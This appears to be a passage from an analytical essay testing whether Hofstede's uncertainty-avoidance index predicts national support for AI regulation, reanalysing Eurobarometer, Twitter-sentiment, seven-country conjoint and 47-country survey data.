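Hofstede's speed-limit example counts against the idea that high-scoring publics want strict safety rules in general, because the high-scoring countries in it have laxer limits. Germany has strict privacy law but no general speed limit on its motorways. Hofstede's distinction can explain both if the misuse of personal data is an uncertainty and speeding is a known risk. But a theorist could just as easily classify the two after looking at the laws. To make a real prediction about AI, a researcher has to classify its dangers before seeing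 the polls.

If auditors find that a hiring program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, the harm seems closer to a risk, because it is specific and has a rate. Catastrophic harm from the most advanced models seems closer to an uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how it would happen, and their estimates of its likelihood range from almost zero to near certainty. Wilczek and colleagues quote a description of AI's benefits, risks and future course as subject to "exceptionally broad and intractable uncertainties". If Hofstede is right, the index should be more closely related to worry about catastrophe than to worry about faulty hiring software.

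The prediction depends, though, on how respondents see the danger. Someone who has read that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may think of it as a risk, even if that estimate is unreliable. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may grow familiar with AI and think of it much as Hofstede's drivers think of speed. The relationship with the index could therefore weaken as AI becomes ordinary, even if the danger does not shrink.

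### Whether a pause reduces ambiguity

A pause in AI development would delay more powerful and less familiar systems. That should appeal to people who dislike the unknown, and Hofstede said that high-scoring societies adopt new technology slowly. But people can be slow to adopt a technology without wanting the state to stop its development.

A pause also creates unknowns, such as how long it would last, who would check that companies complied, whether other countries would carry on, and what would have to happen before work resumed. An anxious public might find an open-ended pause more ambiguous than the present situation. A licence that specifies which tests a model must pass leaves fewer of these questions open, as does a permanent ban.

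Hofstede and his co-authors also wrote that people in high-scoring cultures will sometimes take risks to end an ambiguous situation, such as starting a fight instead of waiting for an opponent to act. If so, people in these cultures might prefer a drastic but definite measure to a mild and vague one. A conjoint experiment could test this by varying the end date, inspections and restart conditions of a proposed AI pause. If people are reacting to ambiguity, clear terms should raise support more in high-scoring countries than in low-scoring ones. Clear terms may not sway people who distrust their government, because they doubt that officials would enforce them.

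Tests of these predictions have to use Hofstede's index. Alipour (2019) complains in *The conceptual difference really matters* that researchers often treat GLOBE's measure of the same name as a substitute.

| Argument | Government rules | Industry self-regulation | Pause | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules reduce threatening ambiguity | More support where the index is higher | Less support, because compliance is voluntary | More support if the terms are clear; no clear prediction if it is open-ended | Among people with equal confidence in officials, support for government rules is no higher in high-scoring countries |
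| People fear AI but doubt officials | Less support than their fear of AI would suggest | Depends on whether they trust companies more than officials | Less support than their fear would suggest, even with clear terms | High-scoring publics have as much confidence in officials as others, or confidence makes no difference to support |

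## Studies that test the score against views of AI

The ten-country study by Wilczek and colleagues appears to be the only published work that includes the uncertainty-avoidance index in a model of what people want from AI rules. In July 2025, Rauchfleisch and colleagues cited it as an exception in research that had mostly ignored culture, and no similar study seems to have appeared since. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a seven-country survey from July 2026, uses an indicator for each country in its models instead of a cultural score. The claim that the index predicts support for AI regulation therefore depends mostly on one paper and its ten country scores.

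### Questions from 2019

Wilczek and colleagues took their opinion data from wave 92.3 of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular poll. GESIS's *Eurobarometer 92.3* (2020), a data archive's page on that wave, dates it to November and December 2019 and lists the AI questions as new, so there are no earlier answers to compare. The poll was taken before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

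One question asked people which statements, if any, described their concerns about AI. The study uses three of the possible answers:

- Accountability: "situations where there is nobody to complain to in case of problems" (39% chose this).
- Responsibility: situations where it is unclear who is responsible, for example after an accident with a self-driving car (50%).
- Discrimination by age, gender, race or nationality, for example in recruitment or lending (44%).

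Respondents who chose accountability were somewhat less likely to choose responsibility (a correlation of −0.15), even though the two sound similar, and those who chose discrimination were less likely to choose either. This suggests that many people picked the statement that bothered them most instead of everything that applied. If so, a country where more people chose accountability was not necessarily more worried about AI overall.

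On the other question, about making sure that AI is developed ethically, 58% of respondents chose "public policy intervention is needed", 18% chose self-regulation by industry, and 24% chose neither. The question does not concern catastrophic harm or the safety of advanced models. A 2026 Eurobarometer did ask about careful regulation "to ensure safety", and 80% of people in the EU agreed with it, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*.

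The figure of 58% is also higher than the official 51% of respondents who wanted public policy intervention, which the European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020) reports for the same survey. The gap may come partly from the countries that the study leaves out and partly from its exclusion of everyone with a missing answer, including on whether they lean left or right. The analysis includes 606 Poles, while the Eurobarometer usually interviews about 1,000 people per country, which suggests that many were excluded. People who can't place themselves politically may well have weaker views on AI regulation too.

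### What went with what

The study uses logistic regression, which models the odds that a person gives a certain answer. If p is the chance of that answer,

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + B × UAI + (other variables)

A coefficient B of 0.015 means each extra index point multiplies the odds by about 1.015 (e^0.015). The other variables are gender, age, education, political ideology, internet use and the type of media system in the country. Wilczek and colleagues included the media system because news coverage may affect how people see AI.

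They wanted to know whether the index is related to worries, and whether the worries are in turn related to preferences. They ran a separate model for each worry, with these coefficients:

| Relation | Accountability | Responsibility | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index and having the worry | 0.015 | 0.010 | −0.002 (not significant) |
| Worry and wanting public intervention | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.736 |
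| Worry and preferring industry self-regulation | −0.263 | 0.358 | −0.163 |
| Index and wanting public intervention, for people with the same worry | −0.002 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) | 0.000 (not significant) |
| Index and preferring self-regulation, for people with the same worry | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Without the worries in the model, the coefficient of the index was −0.001 for public intervention (not significant) and 0.016 for industry self-regulation (significant). Without any controls, people in high-scoring countries were less likely to want public intervention (a correlation of −0.143) and more likely to prefer self-regulation (0.097).

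These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion, where Wilczek and colleagues suggest reasons for a perceived "priority of government regulation over self-regulation" in high-scoring countries. In their own models, people in those countries were no more likely to want government regulation and were more likely to leave the matter to industry. The researchers also suggest that cultural differences may help explain why the AI Act took years to negotiate. National differences in opinion may well have slowed the talks, but the differences in this survey do not fit the theory that a high score makes a public want rules.

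The conclusion depends on the indirect relation. Wilczek and colleagues follow statisticians who argue, correctly, that an indirect relation can exist without an overall one, because opposing effects may cancel it out. Fear of AI combined with doubts about officials would produce this pattern. But the study did not measure confidence in government or anything else that might have cancelled out the indirect relation.

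People who worried about discrimination had about twice the odds of wanting public intervention, a much bigger difference than for either of the other worries. But this worry was slightly less common in high-scoring countries in the raw data, and no more common there with the controls included.

The responsibility result may also mean less than it appears to. The paper says that this worry can lead people to request government regulation "and/or" self-regulation, but respondents could choose only the one statement they agreed with most. People with this worry were less likely to be among the 24% who chose neither kind of regulation. Perhaps people who had already thought about AI were more willing to pick an answer to both questions.

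All the answers come from the same interview, so it isn't clear even whether worries lead people to favour regulation or the other way round. Someone who already favours regulation may notice more reasons for it when an interviewer reads out a list.

### From Denmark to Poland

The paper's best evidence for the index is the indirect link through worry about accountability, because that worry was associated with more support for public intervention and less for self-regulation. The largest gap in the data, 70 points between Denmark (23) and Poland (93), provides a range for judging the size of the effect.

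Over 70 points, the log-odds of worrying about accountability rise by 70 × 0.015 = 1.05. If that change is centred on the overall share of 39%, the share rises from about 28% to 52%, or 25 percentage points. Having the worry then adds 0.319 to the log-odds of wanting public intervention. Near the overall share of 58%, this is worth about 0.58 × 0.42 × 0.319 = 0.078, or 8 points. The product of the two steps is

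0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02

So a change from the lowest score to the highest would raise support for public intervention by about two percentage points through this route. The same calculation for responsibility gives about 1.4 points.

This estimate is approximate because it uses rounded coefficients, treats everyone as an average respondent, and assumes that worry causes the preference and that the relation stays the same across all 70 points. But no reasonable adjustment would turn two points into a large effect. The overall coefficient of −0.001, which includes every route from the score to support, implies that support would *fall* by about two points.

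The two-point rise and the 25-point increase in worry are both estimates for a hypothetical Denmark with Poland's index score but its own media system. In the model, living in Denmark or Sweden instead of Poland or the Czech Republic adds 1.008 to the log-odds of worrying about accountability, which almost cancels the 1.05 from the index. The model therefore implies that actual Danes and Poles of the same age, education and so on differ by only about one percentage point in this worry. It also implies that support for public intervention is about 23 points higher among the Danes.

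### Five pairs of countries

The paper gives no results for individual countries, but the media-system variables sort the ten countries into five pairs, and the published correlations are enough to recover the averages for each pair. If p is the overall share of people who gave an answer, q is the pair's share of all respondents, and r is the correlation between giving the answer and living in that pair of countries, the share within the pair is

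p + r × √[p(1 − p)(1 − q) / q]

For Denmark and Sweden, for example, p is 0.584, q is 0.231 and r is 0.122, which gives 0.694, or 69%.

| Countries | Average UAI | Want public intervention | Prefer industry self-regulation | Worry about accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, Sweden | 26 | 69% | 8% | 42% |
| Ireland, United Kingdom | 35 | 62% | 22% | 35% |
| Austria, Germany | 67 | 57% | 19% | 35% |
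| France, Italy | 80 | 63% | 16% | 50% |
| Czech Republic, Poland | 82 | 39% | 25% | 36% |

France and Italy have almost the same average score as the Czech Republic and Poland, but 63% of people in the first pair wanted public intervention, against 39% in the second. The index can't explain this 24-point gap. Across the five pairs, the correlation between the average score and support for public intervention is about −0.67. With five data points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 in magnitude to be significant, so this is weak evidence that people in high-scoring countries want fewer rules, and it doesn't support the view that they want more.

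Worry about accountability hardly follows the index either. It was more common in Denmark and Sweden than in the higher-scoring Czech Republic and Poland. The positive coefficient of 0.015 must therefore come from differences within the pairs.

The media-system variables have this effect because they give each pair its own baseline. Whatever Denmark and Sweden have in common, including their low scores, becomes part of the baseline. The model can then learn about the index only from whether Swedes differ from Danes, Poles from Czechs, and so on. How much a pair adds depends on the gap between its two scores and on its numbers of respondents, n₁ and n₂:

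n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × gap²

| Pair | Respondents | Gap in UAI | Squared variation | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech Republic, Poland | 854 and 606 | 19 | 127,963 | 65% |
| France, Italy | 682 and 709 | 11 | 42,062 | 21% |
| Denmark, Sweden | 880 and 937 | 6 | 16,337 | 8% |
| Austria, Germany | 848 and 853 | 5 | 10,631 | 5% |
| Ireland, United Kingdom | 760 and 726 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
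| Total | | | 196,993 | |

Ireland and the United Kingdom both score 35, so their 1,486 respondents add nothing to the estimate for the index. About two-thirds of the information comes from comparing Poles with Czechs, and about a fifth from comparing the French with Italians. The personal controls and the logistic form change these shares slightly. The media-system variables remove 96% of the total squared variation in the index, which would otherwise be about 4.5 million. This includes nearly all of the contrast between low-scoring and high-scoring European countries that made these ten seem a good choice.

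Poland scores 19 points higher than the Czech Republic, so a coefficient of 0.015 corresponds to Poles being about 7 percentage points more likely than similar Czechs to worry about accountability (having nobody to complain to). A difference of that size between the two countries would be enough to produce roughly the paper's main result. Uncertainty avoidance might cause such a difference, but Poland is also larger, more religious and more rural than the Czech Republic, and its score is an estimate that does not come from the IBM survey.

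Wilczek and colleagues chose to give Austria and Germany a separate variable from Denmark and Sweden, although they describe all four as having the same type of media system, called democratic corporatist. If they had put the four countries in one group, the 41-point gap between the two pairs' average scores would have largely determined the estimate. The index's coefficient for government regulation would probably have been clearly negative instead of close to zero, because Danes and Swedes were about 7 points more likely than Austrians and Germans to want public intervention, even after the personal controls.

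### Margins of error

Wilczek and colleagues describe ordinary logistic regressions, with no adjustment for the fact that the index takes only nine different values among 7,855 people. For the accountability coefficient, such a regression gives a standard error of about

1 / √(0.39 × 0.61 × 196,993) ≈ 0.0046

The coefficient of 0.015 is more than three times as large, which fits the paper's report that it is significant at the 1% level.

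But countries also differ for reasons unrelated to the index, personal traits or media system. A scandal in the national news would do it, or a translation that makes "nobody to complain to" sound worse in one language than in another. Suppose that such things typically move a country's level of worry by 5 percentage points either way, or 0.2 in log-odds. For a shift of that size, the weights and gaps in the table imply an additional error of about 0.061 × 0.2 = 0.012, so the full standard error is

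√(0.0046² + 0.012²) ≈ 0.013

The coefficient is then only slightly larger than its standard error. Even if the typical shift is only 2.5 points, the standard error is about 0.0076, and the coefficient is about twice that. Twice the standard error is usually just enough for significance at the 5% level, but estimating five baselines and one slope from ten countries leaves only four degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to about 2.8 times.

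Shifts of 5 points are quite plausible, because the two pairs with average scores of 80 and 82 differed by 13 points on this worry.

The small number of countries weakens the results that don't fit the hypothesis as much as those that do. The positive relation between the index and self-regulation depends on the same few contrasts between countries, so it is not good evidence that high-scoring publics trust industry. The lack of a relation with government regulation is no more certain. Even with the optimistic standard error, the 95% range for that coefficient runs from about −0.010 to 0.008. Between Denmark and Poland, this could mean anything from a 17-point fall in support to a 14-point rise. The paper lists the choice of AI risks and the focus on Europe among its limitations, but not the number of countries.

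### Tweets from 117 countries

Rauchfleisch and colleagues covered far more countries but measured a different outcome. They collected tweets about ChatGPT from its launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023 and used one of OpenAI's models to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 500 tweets and found that the model had classified 87% correctly. They used the same model to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. The main analysis covers the 878,264 tweets for which both were available, from 117 countries.

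Their multilevel model gives each country and each occupation its own baseline, drawn from a common distribution. Unlike five fixed baselines for ten countries, this lets differences between countries be used to estimate the index's effect. It also prevents hundreds of thousands of tweets from counting as independent tests of a national score.

The log-odds of a tweet being positive rather than neutral fell by 0.002 for each index point (p = 0.016). Overall, 31% of tweets were positive, so a 70-point increase in the index corresponds to a drop of only about three percentage points in that share. The main model found no significant relation between the index and negative tweets (p = 0.149). Higher scores were also not significantly associated with a later first tweet about ChatGPT, although that result was close to the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057).

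The result for negative tweets depends on the model. When Rauchfleisch and colleagues dropped occupations from the model, which let them use 1.7 million tweets, users in high-scoring countries were slightly more likely to post negative ones (p = 0.006). The relation may have been too weak to detect in the smaller sample, or differences between countries in the mix of occupations on Twitter may look like a cultural difference. Either way, the relation is small. Individualism was more strongly related to negative tweets than uncertainty avoidance was, but the researchers had expected fewer negative tweets from individualist countries and found more.

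Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that people in high-scoring countries may worry more about privacy and so avoid strong opinions on social media. Such caution would explain the shortage of positive tweets, but it should also have produced a shortage of negative ones, and neither model showed one. They also note that Twitter users do not represent national populations and that their data cannot establish causes. Their model does not include national income or the political system, which could each be related to both the index and the tone of tweets.

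### Governments and students

Two other studies come up in discussions of uncertainty avoidance and AI, but neither measures what the public wants from regulation. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compared Hofstede's six dimensions with a score for how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The consultancy Oxford Insights builds that score from 40 indicators of government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

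Komatsu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the uncertainty-avoidance index and readiness across 61 countries, so governments in high-scoring countries tended to be less prepared. They treat each country as one observation, which avoids false precision. With 61 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.52. When they put all six of Hofstede's dimensions into one model, the relation with uncertainty avoidance was no longer significant (p = 0.061), while individualism and long-term orientation still were. They describe the results as associations, not effects, and recommend that future work control for national income, education and digital infrastructure. These controls are especially important because rich countries can afford data centres and skilled officials whatever their culture.

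Singapore and Japan show how loose the relation is. Singapore scores 8 on the index and Japan scores 92, near opposite ends of the scale, yet they rank 2nd and 12th in the world for readiness. Komatsu and colleagues conclude that different cultural profiles can support different routes to readiness. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict where a third country will rank, because it fits both of these countries equally well.

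A government might be slow to adopt AI because its voters demand strict rules, or because it has no money and its voters have hardly thought about AI. A researcher who used the readiness score as a stand-in for opposition to regulation would count both kinds of country as evidence for the same theory.

In the other study, *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025) asked computing students in Canada and South Korea in late 2024 to judge imaginary cases of AI-assisted coding. The Canadians were consistently more likely to call the AI use unethical and against the rules, even though the universities' policies were functionally identical. Harrington and colleagues interpret the difference through Hofstede's dimensions, including uncertainty avoidance, but they did not test any dimension as a predictor and could not have done so with only two countries. The result fits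 poorly with the idea that uncertainty avoidance makes people strict about AI, since South Korea scores 85 and Canada 48.

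## Country scores set beside recent opinion polls

Since the ten-country poll of 2019, researchers have asked people in many more countries about AI rules. Their reports do not compare the results with Hofstede's index, but they include enough country figures for anyone to do so.

### An experiment in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then took part in a conjoint experiment on imaginary proposals for regulating AI.

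A computer randomly set each proposal's goal (people's safety or technological innovation), authors (government authorities or technology firms) and scope (national or international rules). Each respondent chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Safety proposals were therefore as likely as innovation proposals to have government authors or international rules, so any difference in how often people chose the two comes from the goal itself.

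People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Both proposals had the same goal in roughly 43% of the pairs, so the gap implies that about 61% of people chose safety in the pairs where the goals differed. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, and people had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace.

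The table gives each country's average agreement that AI requires regulation, followed by the three preferences in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way. The bottom row combines the paper's country figures with Hofstede's scores and does not appear in the paper.

| Country | UAI | Support for regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
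| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 30 | 5.59 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| India | 40 | 4.77 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| United States | 46 | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 49 | 5.07 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Germany | 65 | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Brazil | 76 | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| Correlation with UAI | | −0.18 | 0.24 | −0.57 | 0.48 |

### Seven points on a graph

For support, the correlation formula works out as follows. The average index value is 48.7 and the average support is 5.28. Multiplying each country's two distances from these averages and adding up the results gives −4.98. The squared distances add up to 1,631 for the index and 0.483 for support, so

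r = −4.98 / √(1,631 × 0.483) ≈ −0.18

If anything, people in the higher-scoring countries supported regulation slightly less. But with seven countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.66. The result is compatible with a strong relation in either direction or with none.

The correlation also depends heavily on which countries were in the survey. It is −0.61 without India and 0.09 without China. A researcher who had picked only six of these seven countries could have reported that higher uncertainty avoidance goes with much less support for AI rules, or that the two are almost unrelated, depending on which country was left out.

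The same figures can be used to test whether the index helps forecast a country's support. A line fitted to six of the countries predicts the seventh's support from its index value. Repeating this for every country gives an average error of 0.29 points on the seven-point scale. Always guessing the average of the other six countries gives an average error of 0.24 points, so the index made the forecasts slightly worse in these data. It also ranked the countries poorly. The country with the higher index value had the higher support in only six of the 21 possible pairs.

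The index would not have improved a forecast of the poll results in these seven countries, which include the world's three most populous, India, China and the United States. Seven countries are too few to show that it would fail elsewhere.

### What the averages hide

India has the lowest support and the most influence on the result, but its average is also among the least reliable. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction in a question about news sources to tick only radio and TikTok. In India, 53% of respondents failed this attention check, the highest share of any country. People who click at random average 4 on a seven-point scale, so inattention alone would lower a country's measured support. The online panel also reached few Indians with little schooling, so the researchers weighted some respondents to count for as many as 17 people. With a standard allowance for such weights, India's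 average has a margin of error of about 0.22 points either way. India's support is still probably the lowest of the seven countries, but how much lower is unclear.

China raises a different problem, which survey researchers call response style. People in some countries tend to agree with survey statements, or avoid the ends of a scale, whatever the subject. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, and Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how Chinese respondents use rating scales rather than what they prefer. Chinese answers on regulation also varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.97 in India.

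Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids this problem, because someone who likes both still has to pick one. Chinese respondents had the highest average support for regulation, but in this choice they showed the weakest preference for safety, and it was not statistically significant.

Which country ranks higher can even depend on whether support is measured by the average score or by the share of people who agree. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjust for age, education, income and several attitudes, China's average support is 0.30 points below the United Kingdom's, but Chinese respondents are more likely than British ones to score 5 or above, meaning that they at least somewhat agree.

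The correlation with Hofstede's index is −0.18 for the raw country averages and 0.02 for the adjusted country differences. The argument that rules appeal to people because they reduce ambiguity predicts more support in high-scoring countries among people with equal confidence in officials. The adjustment holds confidence in government equal, along with other attitudes, and no such pattern appears. However, it also holds equal how risky people think AI is. If unease about the unknown makes AI seem riskier, and that makes people want rules, the adjustment removes part of the effect being tested.

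Response styles don't affect the correlations for the three choices, but these correlations also come from few countries. The largest, −0.57, means that people in high-scoring countries had a weaker preference for governments over firms. The ten-country data from 2019 leaned the same way, although the need-for-rules argument predicts the opposite. All three correlations depend heavily on China, whose index value is an estimate from outside the IBM survey. Without China, the correlation changes from 0.24 to −0.08 for safety, from −0.57 to −0.35 for government and from 0.48 to 0.13 for international rules.

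### People who find AI unpredictable

The survey also asked each person how predictable AI's consequences for society are. This question is closer to Hofstede's concept of uncertainty avoidance than any other in recent polling on AI rules, and it lets researchers examine individuals' views directly instead of inferring them from a national score.

People who found AI unpredictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who found it predictable. Lundgren and Tallberg registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, so they did not pick it out of many possible patterns afterwards. The result supports one part of the cultural theory, that uncertainty about AI is associated with wanting regulation to protect people.

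But people who found AI unpredictable were not more likely to think that it needs regulation (the correlation was −0.07). People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to support regulation, but the correlation was only 0.11. So uncertainty about AI seems to affect what people want rules to do much more than whether they want rules. Most cross-national polls look only at general support, so a comparison based on them would miss this.

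The correlation pools all seven countries, so differences between countries could hide a positive relation within each of them. The experiment randomly assigned the features of the proposals but not people's beliefs about AI, so it can't show that perceived unpredictability causes the preference for safety. The survey also didn't measure whether people feel threatened by unpredictability, which is what Hofstede's definition is about. An investor, for example, may find AI unpredictable and like it for that reason.

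The individual answers also fit the argument that people may fear AI but doubt officials. People who saw AI as risky tended to have less confidence in their government (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who found it unpredictable (−0.25). The evidence is weaker for the argument's next step, that this doubt reduces support for regulation. With other traits held equal, people with high confidence in government scored only 0.12 points higher on support for regulation than people with low confidence, a difference too small to be significant.

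However, that question did not specify who would regulate. When the proposals named either governments or firms as the regulator, people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government. Distrust of officials may therefore affect whom people want to write the rules without affecting whether they want rules at all.

Other personal traits had much clearer links with support. With all else equal, people over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35. The most educated scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, high earners 0.62 points higher than low earners, and people who saw AI as risky 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. Along the line through the seven countries, support falls by only 0.14 points from China's index value to Brazil's. Differences between the seven national averages account for less than 3% of the variation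 in individual answers, a share similar to that at IBM.

### Forty-seven countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 47 countries, so its results depend much less on which countries were chosen than those of a smaller survey. It found that 70% of people think AI regulation is necessary, 17% think it is not, and the rest are unsure.

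Agreement was highest in Finland, at 86%, and lowest in India, at 48%, followed by the United Arab Emirates, at 57%. None of these countries is near either end of Hofstede's scale. Finland scores 59, India scores 40, and the Emirates share the Arab countries' score of 68. A majority supported regulation in 46 of the 47 countries, so predicting a majority everywhere, without any cultural data, would have been wrong for only one country.

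People in the study also gave their views on four statements about existing AI regulation, such as that current laws help ensure AI is safe. Based on their combined answers, 43% overall considered existing rules and safeguards adequate. If high uncertainty avoidance makes people want more rules, that share should be lower in countries that score high on the index.

Hofstede gives only regional scores for four of the 47 countries: Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The other 43 divide as follows.

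| UAI | Countries | Average share who consider existing rules adequate | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 40 | 6 | 41% | Sweden, 26% | China, 69% |
| 40 to 59 | 11 | 39% | Finland and New Zealand, 23% | India, 73% |
| 60 to 79 | 8 | 44% | Germany, 33% | Brazil, 54% |
| 80 and above | 18 | 40% | Japan, 23% | Costa Rica, 51% |

The averages hardly change from one group to the next, while countries within a group differ by 20 points or more. Across all 43 countries, the correlation between the index and satisfaction with existing rules is −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.38 to 0.22. Unlike the seven-country result, this rules out a strong relation in either direction, although a modest one remains possible. Without China and India, where people are exceptionally satisfied, the correlation is 0.12.

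The index is no better at predicting attitudes to AI itself. In the same survey, the share of respondents who thought the benefits of AI outweigh its risks ranged from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria. Across the 43 countries, that share correlates with the index at −0.07.

Satisfaction with existing rules is an imperfect measure of demand for new ones. In the survey, 83% of people were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so most were judging rules they did not know about. Satisfaction also correlated strongly, at 0.67, with trust in AI. People who trust the technology may assume that somebody has made it safe, so the measure probably captures general confidence as well as opinion about law.

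The figures on worry about AI support the cultural theory most. Concern about negative outcomes was lowest in China, at 67%, and highest in Greece, at 87%, which also has the highest index value. But the University of Melbourne and KPMG found few differences between countries on this question, and concern in the Netherlands, which has a middling index value of 53, was only two percentage points lower than in Greece.

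The Dutch figure had been only 67% in 2022, two years earlier. In Germany, concern rose from 65% to 79% over the same period. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks changed even more, falling from 71% to 44% in Brazil and from 72% to 55% in India. ChatGPT was released between the two polls. A fixed index cannot forecast these changes, which are about as large as most of the differences between countries.

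### The ten European countries again

The original index replicated best in Europe, so a European comparison is a fairer test of it. All ten countries from the 2019 study are also among the 47.

| Country | UAI | Consider existing rules adequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 23 | 36% |
| Sweden | 29 | 26% |
| Ireland | 35 | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 33% |
| Germany | 65 | 33% |
| Austria | 70 | 39% |
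| Czech Republic | 74 | 36% |
| Italy | 75 | 43% |
| France | 86 | 32% |
| Poland | 93 | 47% |

The correlation here is 0.64, just above the 0.63 needed for statistical significance. People in high-scoring countries tended to be more satisfied with existing AI rules, the opposite of what we would expect if they felt a greater need for rules. Differences in AI law probably don't explain this, since the European Union's AI Act covers every country on the list except the United Kingdom.

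But this result deserves little weight, because these surveys allow a dozen or more such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the threshold by chance. Adding the other 15 European countries in the survey, such as Finland, Norway, Belgium and Greece, reduces the correlation to 0.20, well below the 0.40 needed to pass the threshold with 25 countries.

The ten countries also show that a significant correlation may be of little use for forecasting. Predicting each country from a line fitted to the other nine gives an average error of 5.2 percentage points, the same as guessing the average of the other nine. The line does better for Poland, where it misses by 9 points instead of 13, but much worse for Denmark, where it misses by 9 points and the simple average misses by less than one.

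Respondents to the 2026 Eurobarometer chose between careful regulation of AI and as few restrictions as possible. The Brussels Times reported that Belgians were as likely as people in the EU as a whole to choose careful regulation, and slightly more likely to choose few restrictions (18% against 15%). Belgium's uncertainty-avoidance score of 94 is one of the highest in Europe, so if the scores predicted support for regulation, Belgian support should have been clearly above the EU average. The Belgian result doesn't fit that prediction, but one country is weak evidence.

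### Trust in one's own government

Hofstede's writings suggest that people in high-scoring countries should have less confidence in officials. Greece, which has the highest score on his index, and Singapore, which has the lowest, fit this quite well. In the 25-country survey behind Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* summarises a different survey, in which 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, against an average of 54%.

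The fit does not extend to the middle of the scale, where a country's score is almost no help in predicting whether people trust their government to regulate AI. Indonesia and the United States have similar scores, 48 and 46. But in the survey that Stanford HAI summarises, 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

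The two surveys can't be combined into one comparison because they word the question differently, and the wording affects the answers. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", while in the other survey 31% trusted their government to do so responsibly. Differences in timing and samples may explain part of this 13-point gap, but a gap that large within one country could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference between two countries.

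Trust in the European Union to regulate AI also varies widely among its members. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trust it, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy. Greece and Italy have the higher index values, as the theory predicts, but this trust is also closely tied to people's general opinion of the EU. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trust it to regulate AI, against 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Within Poland, opinion of the EU therefore predicts this trust far better than the country's index value, which is the same for both groups.

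Pew Research Center also found that people who worry about AI tend to trust regulators less. In Greece, 62% of those whose main feeling about AI is excitement have confidence in the EU as its regulator, but only 30% of those whose main feeling is concern do. Answers about people's own countries show a similar pattern. This agrees with the seven-country survey, which found a negative correlation between perceived risk and confidence in government. Together, these findings support the idea that the people who most want protection from AI often have the least faith in those who would provide it. However, this pattern is among individuals, and it could hold even if countries with high uncertainty-avoidance scores did not differ from those with low scores.

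### Pauses, prohibitions and treaties

None of these surveys included questions about extreme-risk measures. No published poll appears to have used the same question in enough countries to test Hofstede's index against views on pausing AI development, banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), agreeing a treaty or preventing human extinction. The American polls on licences and on a halt to development cover only one country, so they can't show a correlation across countries.

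The nearest substitute is the warfare part of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Its introduction described attack drones, automated defences and missiles that can operate with little or no human oversight. These are more alarming than hiring software but still fall well short of a catastrophe that threatens humanity. The preference for safety was 14 percentage points for warfare and 12 each for the workplace and policing, a smaller difference than we would expect if unfamiliar dangers made people much keener on safety. China and India had the weakest preference for safety in warfare, as they did in the other two areas.

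The survey questions closest to a treaty are those about international rules. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found majorities for international AI laws in every country, from 60% to 86%, but respondents could also endorse national rules, and most did. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose, the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty on the most advanced models would need both countries. These two exceptions could not have been predicted from the index, where China scores 30 and the United States 46, because Britain and India score between them and both preferred international rules.

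Neither the experiment nor the 2026 Eurobarometer offered a pause or a ban as an option. Every proposal in the experiment would have let AI development continue under some rules, and the Eurobarometer offered a choice between careful regulation and few restrictions. A Eurobarometer respondent who wanted development to stop would have had to choose careful regulation, along with people who wanted only modest safeguards.

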